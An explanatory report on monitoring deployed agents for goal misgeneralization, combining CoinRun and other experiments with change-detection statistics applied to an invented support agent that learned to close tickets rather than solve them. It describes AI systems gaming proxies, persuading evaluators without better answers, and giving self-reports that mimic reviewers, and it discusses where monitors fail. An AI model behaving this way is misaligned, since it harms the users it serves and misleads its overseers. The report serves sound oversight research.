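# Detecting when a deployed agent's learned proxies stop tracking the intended goal

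## Learned proxies, broken correlations and the idea of a change alarm

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which an agent was trained to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end, still dodging the hazards. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics with roots in industrial quality control, deals with raising an alarm soon after a stream of data changes, without too many false alarms. The practical question is whether such an alarm can detect when the goal a deployed agent learned to pursue stops serving what its designers wanted.

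### The CoinRun experiments

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a test for agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. The level ends when the agent hits an obstacle and dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

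Those rules leave the goal ambiguous, since "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goal an agent would learn. They trained one on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on new levels with the coin at random positions. The agent sometimes bumped into the coin but generally ignored it and went to the end. They also trained agents with the coin at a random spot in 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of training levels. Agents trained on a higher percentage of these levels ran past the coin less often in testing.

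For a plain success rate the best source is a later rerun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on the same number of levels and steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. That sounds like an agent that has half learned the right goal, until one looks at the comparison: a blind routine that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the other 3.63 points. In one recorded level it jumps against the right-hand wall over and over with the coin in plain view behind it. (For scale, an agent that the same team retrained to go for the coin reached 71.70 per cent. Their 59 per cent also differs a good deal from what Koch and colleagues charted, and one of that earlier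 team told them the two groups had used different baselines.)

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with another learning algorithm, ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes. As a control, they made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so the coins it did collect were ones it happened to meet on its route. Training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to fix the fault, and the resulting agent sought the coin wherever it lay. The accompanying page of *coinrun videos* shows an agent trained without this change dodging monsters, reaching the end and staying there until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

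It is hard to say exactly what the agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. "Move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the end wall", although the latter also fits everything above. In a revised version of their paper, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Someone relying on the critic's estimates would therefore have inferred a different goal than someone watching the agent move.

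### A wrong aim, a lost skill and a wrong reward

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to bring about. The *learned proxy* is what the agent actually pursues in its behaviour, which coincided with the intended goal in training. Neither term requires a goal to be explicitly represented inside the agent. Koch and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does. The *proxy break* is the moment when pursuing the learned proxy stops reliably serving the intended goal.

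Armstrong and colleagues formalize the definition of goal misgeneralization, using R for the intended reward and R′ for the proxy. In the training environments, the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, matches both the policy that maximizes R and the policy that maximizes R′. In the new environments, it matches only the policy that maximizes R′. Good behaviour in training is therefore no evidence about which of the two the agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it can result in goal misgeneralization.

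Losing a capability is a different failure from goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues show both in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent's goal misgeneralized. It followed that bot smoothly through the obstacles while its score fell below zero, even though it received the score as an input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a capability failure in CoinRun by altering the contrast of the image the agent received.

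Shah and colleagues add a condition to the earlier definition: the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they take to mean that it could do so after a little tuning.

Watching for clumsiness can miss a proxy break, because a measure of competence can detect a broken agent but doesn't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Koch and colleagues took simulated paths through a grid and calculated the probability that a goal-directed agent, rather than a mechanical rule, had produced them. Paths that led reliably to the right square and paths that led reliably to the wrong square both scored 0.9999. Only the paths of a broken policy scored low, at 0.07.

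A wrongly specified reward is a fault in the designers' instructions, and an agent can score well on it without doing what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which training on human feedback rewarded AI systems for persuading their evaluators that an answer was right, and the systems learned to do so without their answers getting any better. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and it fell when the coin moved. A fall in a correct reward is evidence that the agent's proxy has stopped tracking the goal, whereas a wrong reward can stay high throughout. Detecting such a fall requires someone to keep measuring the reward after deployment, and there may be nobody doing so.

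### The support agent

The rest of this report uses an invented example, in which a company trains an agent to handle customer support tickets. The intended goal is to solve customers' problems, and the developers correctly rewarded the agent for solved problems in training. But 95 per cent of the tickets it closed in training were solved, and the agent learned to get tickets closed instead. Then the company changes its product. This change is the proxy break, because the old advice now fixes fewer problems, some customers give up and let their tickets lapse, and only 80 per cent of closed tickets are solved. The agent still closes as many tickets as before, just as quickly.

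Shah and colleagues imagine a similar but more advanced agent, a coding system that learned to get people to click "merge" on its changes. Writing useful code was the best way to do that until the system became capable of other methods.

Closing tickets was never a perfect proxy, and in that respect the support agent resembles the one in Keys and Chests, another of Koch and colleagues' experiments, more than the one in CoinRun. In Keys and Chests, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so pursuing keys worked well. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

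An agent's own actions can break a proxy, even if nothing changes in the outside world. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and shields give protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to favour shields, which were useful because monsters were nearly always present. When run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters partway through, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although it no longer needed protection.

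How often this happens in practice is an open question. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. More varied training helps, as CoinRun shows, but designers have to foresee which fixed features of the training environment will change after deployment. Other work tries to predict the learned goal before deployment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Even with both approaches, there is still reason to monitor the agent during deployment. Shah and colleagues recommend this but do not say how to do it.

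### What a change alarm does

Suppose for the moment that somebody checks every closed ticket, which few companies could afford. The checker counts the unsolved tickets in each batch of 20:

1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 0, 1, 1, 4, 3, 5, 4

This is a *monitored stream*, a series of measurements in the order they arrive. The product changed just before the ninth batch, so the ninth batch is the *change point*, the time at which the stream's distribution changes. The checker doesn't know the change point because it sees only the measurements. The average is one unsolved ticket per batch before the change point and four from then on.

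A rule that raises an alarm at three or more unsolved tickets fires on the fifth batch, when nothing has changed, which is a *false alarm*. A rule that requires five or more does not fire until the eleventh batch. Its *detection delay*, the number of observations between the change point and the alarm, is two batches. Over those last three batches, 12 customers left with their problems unsolved, compared with about three expected at the old rate.

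If tickets are independent, the average number of batches before a false alarm, called the *mean time to false alarm*, is about 13 for the rule that fires at three and about 390 for the rule that fires at five. But the rule that fires at five takes longer to detect a change, with an average delay of 1.7 batches instead of 0.3, counting an alarm in the first changed batch as no delay.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same tension with a change too small to see by eye. In a simulated stream, the average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, amid random noise ten times as large as the rise. The alarm is a CUSUM, which adds up evidence across observations, whereas the two rules above use one batch at a time. At one threshold, it fires 60 observations after the change. Halving the threshold causes a false alarm at observation 112. This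 single run does not show how the alarm performs on average. How long the delay lasts also depends on how often observations arrive, since 60 observations take two months at one a day but one second at 60 a second.

Running an ordinary significance test after every ticket, and raising the alarm whenever the p-value drops below 0.05, makes the overall chance of a false alarm higher than 5 per cent. (The p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if nothing has changed.) The 5 per cent error rate applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance, and every further test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states that, with most common tests, someone who keeps testing as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

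Repeated testing raises the false positive rate well before the limit. In simulations for *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a study of online product experiments, it pushed the error rate to more than twice the nominal rate by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which no effect existed and tested after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The nominal 5 per cent test gave a false positive in about 35 per cent of 1,000 runs.

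A test that pools all the data since the start is also slow to detect a recent change, even after its error rate is corrected. After 10,000 tickets at the old rate, 100 tickets at the new one raise the overall share of unsolved tickets only from 5 per cent to 5.15. A change alarm therefore has to discount old evidence. Any such alarm will eventually go off falsely if it runs for long enough, so its designers fix a mean time to false alarm instead of a probability of never being wrong.

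### Why delay costs more when the agent is competent

If the support agent lost its skills, tickets would pile up and the company would soon notice. If the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong aim, it closes as many tickets as before, just as quickly, so the usual signs of trouble are missing while the harm accumulates. At 1,000 closed tickets a day, the fall in the share of problems solved from 95 to 80 per cent leaves 150 more customers with unsolved problems for each day it goes undetected. A faster agent would leave more.

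Each action can also do more harm. Koch and colleagues argue that an incapable agent risks only accidents, while a capable one with the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly, and does worse as it becomes more capable. The sphere-visiting agent is a small example. It got a heavily negative score by following the wrong bot, when standing still would usually have scored 0 or 1. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when an agent built on a language model performs a long task, even a small gap between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

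Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer remained. As it became good at chopping, it stripped most of its worlds bare. Where trees always had some small chance of growing back, the agent eventually learned to chop less and the trees recovered. In versions where that chance fell to zero once the last tree was gone, the trees never came back, so an alarm would have had to sound before then.

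## Stating which change the monitor must detect

Designers of a monitor for the support agent need to define the change it should detect in terms they could, at least in principle, compute from data. "Closing tickets no longer serves customers" is too vague to compute. Researchers have proposed two definitions that come closer, one based on counting situations and one on correlation. Under either definition, the change may not show up in the data a company can actually collect.

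### The share of distinguishing situations

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies the situations an agent can meet. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In a C-distinguishing situation, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the best achievable score on the intended goal. A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a rise in the share of C-distinguishing situations from α in training to β in deployment, where all other situations are non-distinguishing.

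For the support agent, each ticket is one situation, worth 1 if the problem is solved and 0 if not. A password reset is non-distinguishing if the agent can close the ticket only by getting the customer back into the account. A billing fault is distinguishing if the agent can also close the ticket without fixing the fault, by sending help articles until the customer gives up. Suppose the agent closes both kinds of ticket at the same rate, and solves every non-distinguishing ticket it closes but none of the distinguishing ones, all of which an agent with the right goal would have solved. The 5 per cent of closed tickets that stayed unsolved in training are then the distinguishing ones, so α is 0.05. After the product change, β is 0.20.

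A ticket that nobody could have solved is non-distinguishing, however bad the outcome for the customer, because an agent with the right goal would have done no better. So unsolved tickets can increase because the product has become harder to support, without a proxy break.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can leave the fault in place. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so the proof allows it to fall short by some margin ε, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy and, after the shift, falls short on the intended goal by more than β times C. In the ticket example, pursuing closure alone loses at most 5 points in training and about 20 afterwards. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not establish how often. In their maze experiments, the share of training mazes needed to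 correct the behaviour varied with the task. A simulated mouse whose cheese usually lay in the corner kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes was enough to stop the mouse heading for the dish.

The definition compares training with deployment, but a monitor observes only deployment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes between training and deployment from changes during deployment. If the share of distinguishing tickets is 20 per cent from the first day of deployment, the deployed stream contains no change point, and the monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the stream with training records.

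### Correlation over the states an agent visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a correlation instead. They wrote their definition for rewards that designers specify badly, but it carries over to a learned proxy. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the intended reward if r is positive, where

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(intended reward − its mean) / its standard deviation]

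and the average runs over the states and actions that a reference policy visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The intended reward is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving the two are correlated. When the cars were trained on average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic moved fast on the motorway and stood still on the ramps. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the original correlation gave almost no information about what happens when a car does. The correlation broke down in the same way in all five environments they tried.

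The policy changed in that example, but the correlation can also fall under a fixed policy, because it is an average over visited states and a change in the world alters which states the agent visits. Suppose the support agent closes 80 per cent of all tickets and the unclosed ones stay unsolved. The correlation between "closed" and "solved" is 0.89 when 5 per cent of tickets are distinguishing and 0.67 when 20 per cent are, although only the mix of tickets has changed.

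Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the average proxy reward stays the same, the intended reward can fall by at most

σ × √((1 − r²) χ²) / r

where σ is the standard deviation of the intended reward under the reference policy and χ² measures how far the visited states and actions have moved. They state the result for a change of policy, but the algebra uses only the two distributions of visits, so it also holds when the world changes. For the tickets, χ² is 0.47 and the limit comes to 15 fewer solved problems per 100 tickets. The actual fall is 12, from 76 to 64.

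The limit fails where it would be most useful to a monitor, because χ² is infinite if the new product generates a type of ticket the agent has never seen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering the worst case. On states and actions the reference policy never visits, the intended reward can be arbitrarily low without affecting r.

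Another drawback of correlation as an alarm criterion is that it can fall when the proxy has not broken. If the support agent closed 99 per cent of tickets instead of 80, and still solved 95 per cent of those it closed, the correlation would drop from 0.89 to 0.40 because almost every ticket would be closed. The share of closed tickets that are solved is a steadier measure for this agent.

### Four cases and the streams that move

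Both definitions rest on quantities that a company rarely observes directly. It can record the agent's inputs and actions, perhaps its internal signals, and the outcomes of some tickets. The cause of a change determines which of these records shift. Wibowo and colleagues list five parts of an agent's interaction with the world that can differ: the starting state, the way the agent observes it, the implementation of the policy, the way the world responds, and the reward. Four cases cover most of what matters for the support agent.

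| Case | Inputs | Actions | Internal signals | Share of closed tickets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless input shift: more customers write in Spanish, and the agent serves them equally well | Move | May move | Usually move | Unchanged |
| Shift towards distinguishing tickets: more billing faults, fewer password resets | Move | May move | Usually move | Falls |
| Hidden change: customers send the same messages, but the usual advice no longer works | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
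| Changed agent: the company installs a new or compressed version of the model | Unchanged at first | Usually move | Move | May rise, fall or stay |

The product change in the running example could belong to either of the two middle rows. The inputs change if customers mention the new feature in their messages, but the change is hidden if they describe their problems in the same words as before. A real launch would probably produce both kinds of message.

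In a hidden change, the internal signals do not move, because the same inputs put through the same network produce the same distribution of activations and replies. In the last row, the internal signals move even when the update is an improvement, because the new version computes different things from the same messages.

### Why no rule can detect a hidden change from the wrong stream

Let X₁, X₂, … be the monitored stream and let T be the observation at which some rule raises its alarm. Whether T ≤ n depends only on X₁, …, Xₙ, plus any random numbers the rule generates for itself. Suppose that the stream has the same joint distribution whether or not the proxy breaks at time ν. Then, for every n,

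P(T ≤ n, if the proxy breaks at ν) = P(T ≤ n, if it never breaks)

because both sides are the probability of the same event under the same distribution. The alarm therefore comes no sooner after a break than it would have come anyway. A more sophisticated statistic does not help, since it too is a function of X₁, …, Xₙ.

Suppose the company monitors the number of tickets closed, which the break leaves unchanged, and uses a batch-by-batch rule with a mean time to false alarm of 390 batches. After the break, the rule takes about 390 more batches to fire on average, which is nearly eight days at 1,000 tickets a day, and the break would not have caused the alarm.

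Statisticians use the *KL divergence* to measure the average evidence per observation, in log-likelihood units, that one distribution rather than another produced the data. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Xie and colleagues show that after a change, the log-likelihood evidence grows on average by exactly this amount per observation, so if the divergence is zero, the evidence does not grow on average.

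This gives a way to compare the two middle rows of the table. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main set-up, the agent observes everything about its situation, so the share of distinguishing situations cannot rise without a change in the inputs. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent produces a divergence in the inputs of at least 0.14 per ticket. When the agent cannot see part of the situation, such as whether the advice still works, the share can rise with zero divergence.

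The proof requires the whole sequence to keep its distribution, so matching first observations are not enough. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side through a camera. Then the probability of starting on the left drops to 0.3, and the camera begins to show a mirror image. The agent observes "left" 70 per cent of the time both before and after, so a count of its first observations cannot reveal the change. Once the agent moves, its movements appear mirrored, which can reveal it. Similarly, customers can reveal a hidden change by writing in again a week later because the fix did not work.

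*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) already described changes that alter the relation between inputs and labels, but not the inputs, as undetectable without true labels. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this limit for monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own errors, and tests it on image and stock data. It measures detection by the probability that a shifted batch gets a higher alarm score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On batches of 10,000 images, the pooled scores reached 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. The second result was guaranteed, because identical images produce identical scores.

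The result on stocks is more informative. For a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks, Sanderink's pooled error estimates scored about 0.55 at separating bad trading days from good ones, while an index built from the model's realised performance scored 0.72. The test is a simulation on historical data from one group of stocks, but it points to the remedy the proof implies, monitoring a data stream that the break changes.

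### A visible shift may be harmless

The same proof limits input monitoring even when the inputs do change. Suppose customers at two companies start writing in Spanish, at the same rate and in the same words, but the agent's advice works for these customers at only one company. The input streams have the same distribution, so any rule that reads only inputs fires equally often at both. Such a rule can detect the Spanish but can't show which company has a problem.

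Whether a shift does harm also depends on what the agent learned. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes two classifiers that had learned from different views of the same data. One shift ruined the second classifier's performance without affecting the first's. This matters even more for learned goals. More billing faults do no harm if the agent learned to solve problems but a good deal of harm if it learned to close tickets, and the company cannot tell from its inbox which agent it has. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) complain more generally in *The Window Dilemma* that a yes-or-no drift alarm reveals very little about whether the drift matters.

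The usual approach is to define harm by its consequences. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful when it raises the model's expected loss too far above its nominal level. For the support agent, the loss could be 1 for each ticket closed without being solved, with a nominal level of 0.05. The company still has to decide how large an increase to tolerate, and over what period. The paper averages the loss over all steps so far, so a long period of low loss would slow the monitor's response to a recent change. The definition covers more than proxy breaks, since a product that nobody could support would also raise the loss.

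Some recent methods try to detect harmful shifts without observing the loss. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews one that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. That estimate is also a learned proxy, so it too can stop tracking what it is meant to measure.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) takes a different approach for models that classify tabular data. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set. These two aims conflict less on harmfully shifted data, where the model is less confident, than on familiar data, so the model does better on the labelled set. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However,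 the paper's proof covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it assumes failed on all ten benchmarks where it was checked. The method also seems unlikely to transfer to the support agent, because it relies on the model being uncertain where it fails, and an agent that is good at closing tickets may be confident about how to close an unfamiliar one.

### Predicting the proxy from the training history

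A company that knew which proxy its agent had learned could identify the distinguishing tickets and count them as they arrive. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* takes a step towards identifying learned proxies. Its agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and some trained in two stages with different objects. The agents then chose between pairs of objects in new mazes. Their choices were fairly consistent, and scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted its more frequent pick in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

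That percentage measures only how consistent the preferences were. To predict the preferences from the training history, the paper simulates how training changes the value of each feature, using one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents. The simulation successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

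A monitor could use a list of proxies the agent may have learned. If the support agent's developers first rewarded it for closing tickets and only later for solving problems, the persistence of early goals would be a reason to suspect that it still aims to close tickets. The monitor would then track the share of tickets where closing the ticket and solving the problem don't coincide. The evidence that early goals persist comes from one network design, one training algorithm and mazes whose relevant features the researchers chose. Nobody has a list of the relevant features for customer support. Even a correct forecast of the proxy would not reveal a change that the monitor can't otherwise observe.

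### Asking the agent

The simplest monitor would ask the agent, after each ticket, whether it had solved the problem. Suppose that in training, reviewers read the transcript of each ticket and judge without error whether the agent's answer was right. An agent that reports its own best guess gets full marks, but so does one that reports whatever a reviewer would conclude. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training may produce the second agent if the reviewers would make mistakes under some other conditions and the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training. If the reviewers make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, the paper proves that every agent that stays optimal under all shifts in conditions simulates the reviewers.

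The theorem's assumptions are demanding. No real agent is optimal under every shift, and the maze experiments suggest that real training favours some goals over others, although they are no evidence that it favours honesty. The theorem also concerns training by feedback on behaviour. It applies to a monitor built on the agent's own reports, or on a judge model trained in the same way, because those reports may still look normal after the break. It does not limit a change detector whose data come from an independent check of whether the customer's problem went away.

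Making the agent honest would not solve the problem either. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes. After a hidden change, the support agent observes the same things as before, so it would still think the advice most likely worked and would honestly report the ticket as solved.

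## Setting the alarm: false alarms against delay

An *audit*, meaning an independent check of whether the customer's problem went away, gives the monitor data that does change when the proxy breaks. Someone contacts the customer or tries out the advice, and records whether the closed ticket was really solved. Audits are expensive, so suppose the company audits one closed ticket in 50, chosen at random, or 20 a day. Suppose also that the results are independent and that the company knows the share of closed tickets that are unsolved before the product change (5 per cent) and after it (20 per cent), although in practice it rarely knows the second figure in advance.

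### Adding up the evidence

Let f₀ be the pre-change distribution of audit results and f₁ the post-change distribution. Each result x gets a score, its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

An unsolved ticket is four times as likely after the change, so it scores ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. A solved ticket is slightly less likely after the change, so it scores ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. About eight solved tickets offset one unsolved one.

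After the change, the average score is the KL divergence of the post-change distribution from the pre-change one:

D(f₁‖f₀) = 0.20 × 1.39 + 0.80 × (−0.17) = 0.14

Before the change, the average score is −D(f₀‖f₁) = −0.094, the negative of the divergence in the other direction. A plain running total of the scores therefore drifts down until the change and up afterwards. This makes it a poor alarm, because after 1,000 normal audits the total would be near −94, and it would take about 670 audits at the new rate to climb back to zero.

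The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, which is to reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

This is the *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, and it raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold h. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), Page wanted a method that was easy to run and worked well in quality control, and the theory of why it works came later. Walter Shewhart's earlier charts judged each measurement alone, as the two batch rules for unsolved tickets did. The CUSUM has since been applied to AI agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs one on a measure of how surprising each monitored channel is.

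Here is the calculation for ten audits.

| Audit | Result | Score | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | Solved | −0.17 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | Unsolved | +1.39 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| 4 | Solved | −0.17 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| 5 | Solved | −0.17 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 6 | Solved | −0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 7 | Unsolved | +1.39 | 1.91 | 2.26 |
| 8 | Solved | −0.17 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
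| 9 | Unsolved | +1.39 | 3.13 | 3.47 |
| 10 | Unsolved | +1.39 | 4.51 | 4.86 |

The CUSUM equals the plain total minus the lowest value that total has reached, including its starting value of zero. Here the low point came after the second audit, so the CUSUM measures the evidence for a change just before the third. The results of audits 3 to 10 are e^4.86, or about 129, times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. This ratio overstates the evidence for a change, because the starting point was chosen using the same results.

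### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 4 would have raised an alarm on the tenth audit. To see how often such an alarm would be false, it helps to look at a close relative of the CUSUM, the *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*. For every possible starting audit, it multiplies together the likelihood ratios from that audit onwards, and then it adds up the products. The sum has a simple update:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ), with R₀ = 0

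On the ten audits above, R reaches 532. The CUSUM's 129 is the largest single term in that sum.

When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of the next audit averages exactly 1, so R grows by one per audit on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, use this to bound how often false alarms occur. If the alarm goes off when R reaches B, the average number of audits before a false alarm equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least B. Since e^W never exceeds R while W is positive, a CUSUM with threshold h cannot go off before a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with threshold e^h, so the CUSUM's mean time to false alarm is also at least e^h.

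To make the mean time to false alarm, γ, at least 10,000 audits, the company can set the threshold h to ln 10,000 = 9.21. If the statistic starts at zero, seven unsolved tickets in a row would set off the alarm.

A detector that averages 10,000 audits before a false alarm can still raise one much sooner. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed when the threshold is high. If the average is exactly 10,000 audits, the chance of a false alarm is then about 10 per cent in the first 1,000 audits and 63 per cent in the first 10,000.

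### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, set the standard criterion for delay. Among all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ, find the one that minimizes

sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν₋₁]

where ν is the change point and T is the time of the alarm. In words, this is the average delay if the change comes at the worst moment, after the worst possible run of earlier observations. ("Ess sup" is the worst case over histories, leaving out those of probability zero, and the + 1 counts an alarm on the first changed observation as a delay of one.)

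The CUSUM's average delay is longest when the audits before the change leave the sum at zero, because any positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. The sum also starts at zero, so the worst-case delay equals the average delay when the change comes at the first audit, which is easy to simulate.

Lorden showed that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that no rule beats it by a meaningful ratio as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, went further and proved Page's rule exactly optimal. It has the smallest possible worst-case delay for every γ, provided that the threshold makes the mean time to false alarm exactly γ. To a first approximation that delay is

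ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

The alarm has to gather ln γ units of evidence, at an average of D(f₁‖f₀) per audit.

For the support agent, this gives 9.21/0.14, or about 66 audits. Making the false-alarm limit ten times stricter adds (ln 10)/0.14, or about 16 more audits. At one audit per 50 closed tickets, 66 audits take about 3,300 tickets, or a little over three days. In that time, about 500 more customers are left with unsolved problems than would have been at the old rate.

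The estimated delay of 66 audits is cautious because e^h is only a lower bound on the average number of audits between false alarms. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 9.21 gives an average of nearly 200,000. Lowering the threshold to about 6.3 reduces that average to 10,000 and shortens the delay to about 42 audits. The right threshold usually has no closed formula, so Halme and Koivunen recommend finding it numerically, for example by simulation. A company that relies on the guarantee instead should plan for a delay of about 66 audits.

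In practice a monitor can do much worse than the bound, which assumes that the true likelihood ratio is known. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's framework to a language model that begins to state falsehoods partway through an answer. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens (word fragments). A CUSUM built on a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the onsets it caught, while a simpler linear score took 31.

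### When the break is small

Suppose now that nobody could have solved the original 5 per cent of unsolved tickets, and that the product change makes only 1 per cent of tickets distinguishing. The agent closes the distinguishing tickets without solving them and still fails on 5 per cent of the rest. The share of unsolved tickets rises from 5 to 5.95 per cent, and the divergence falls to about 0.0009 per audit.

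The first-order formula now gives a delay of over 10,000 audits, no better than the delay from an alarm that goes off at random, once every 10,000 audits on average.

The fault lies in the formula and in the threshold of ln γ, which is far too high for such a small change. Two better approximations are available:

mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D(f₀‖f₁)

delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D(f₁‖f₀)

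*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* credits them to Rasul Khan and proves that they become exact as the two distributions converge, under conditions that make the overshoot vanish. The overshoot is the amount by which the sum passes the threshold when it crosses, and it is small here because an unsolved ticket adds only 0.17.

For such a small change, both divergences are close to 0.0009. Setting the mean time to false alarm to 10,000 audits gives e^h − h − 1 ≈ 8.5, so h should be about 2.5. The delay is then about 1,750 audits. With the old threshold of 9.21, false alarms would be nearly 12 million audits apart, but the delay would be over 9,000 audits.

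A delay of 1,750 audits still means about 87,000 closed tickets, or nearly three months. About 830 more customers would have unsolved problems by then, compared with about 500 for the larger break, even though the larger break does far more harm per day. Halving a small change halves the harm per ticket but cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so the delay grows faster than the harm shrinks. An opponent who can choose the size of the shift may exploit this.

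### Other ways to count delay and false alarms

Lorden's criterion can seem pessimistic because it uses a rule's delay under the worst history before the change. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* instead uses E[T − ν | T ≥ ν], the average delay when no false alarm came first, still taken at the worst change point. By this measure, the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures both come close to the best possible delay when false alarms are rare.

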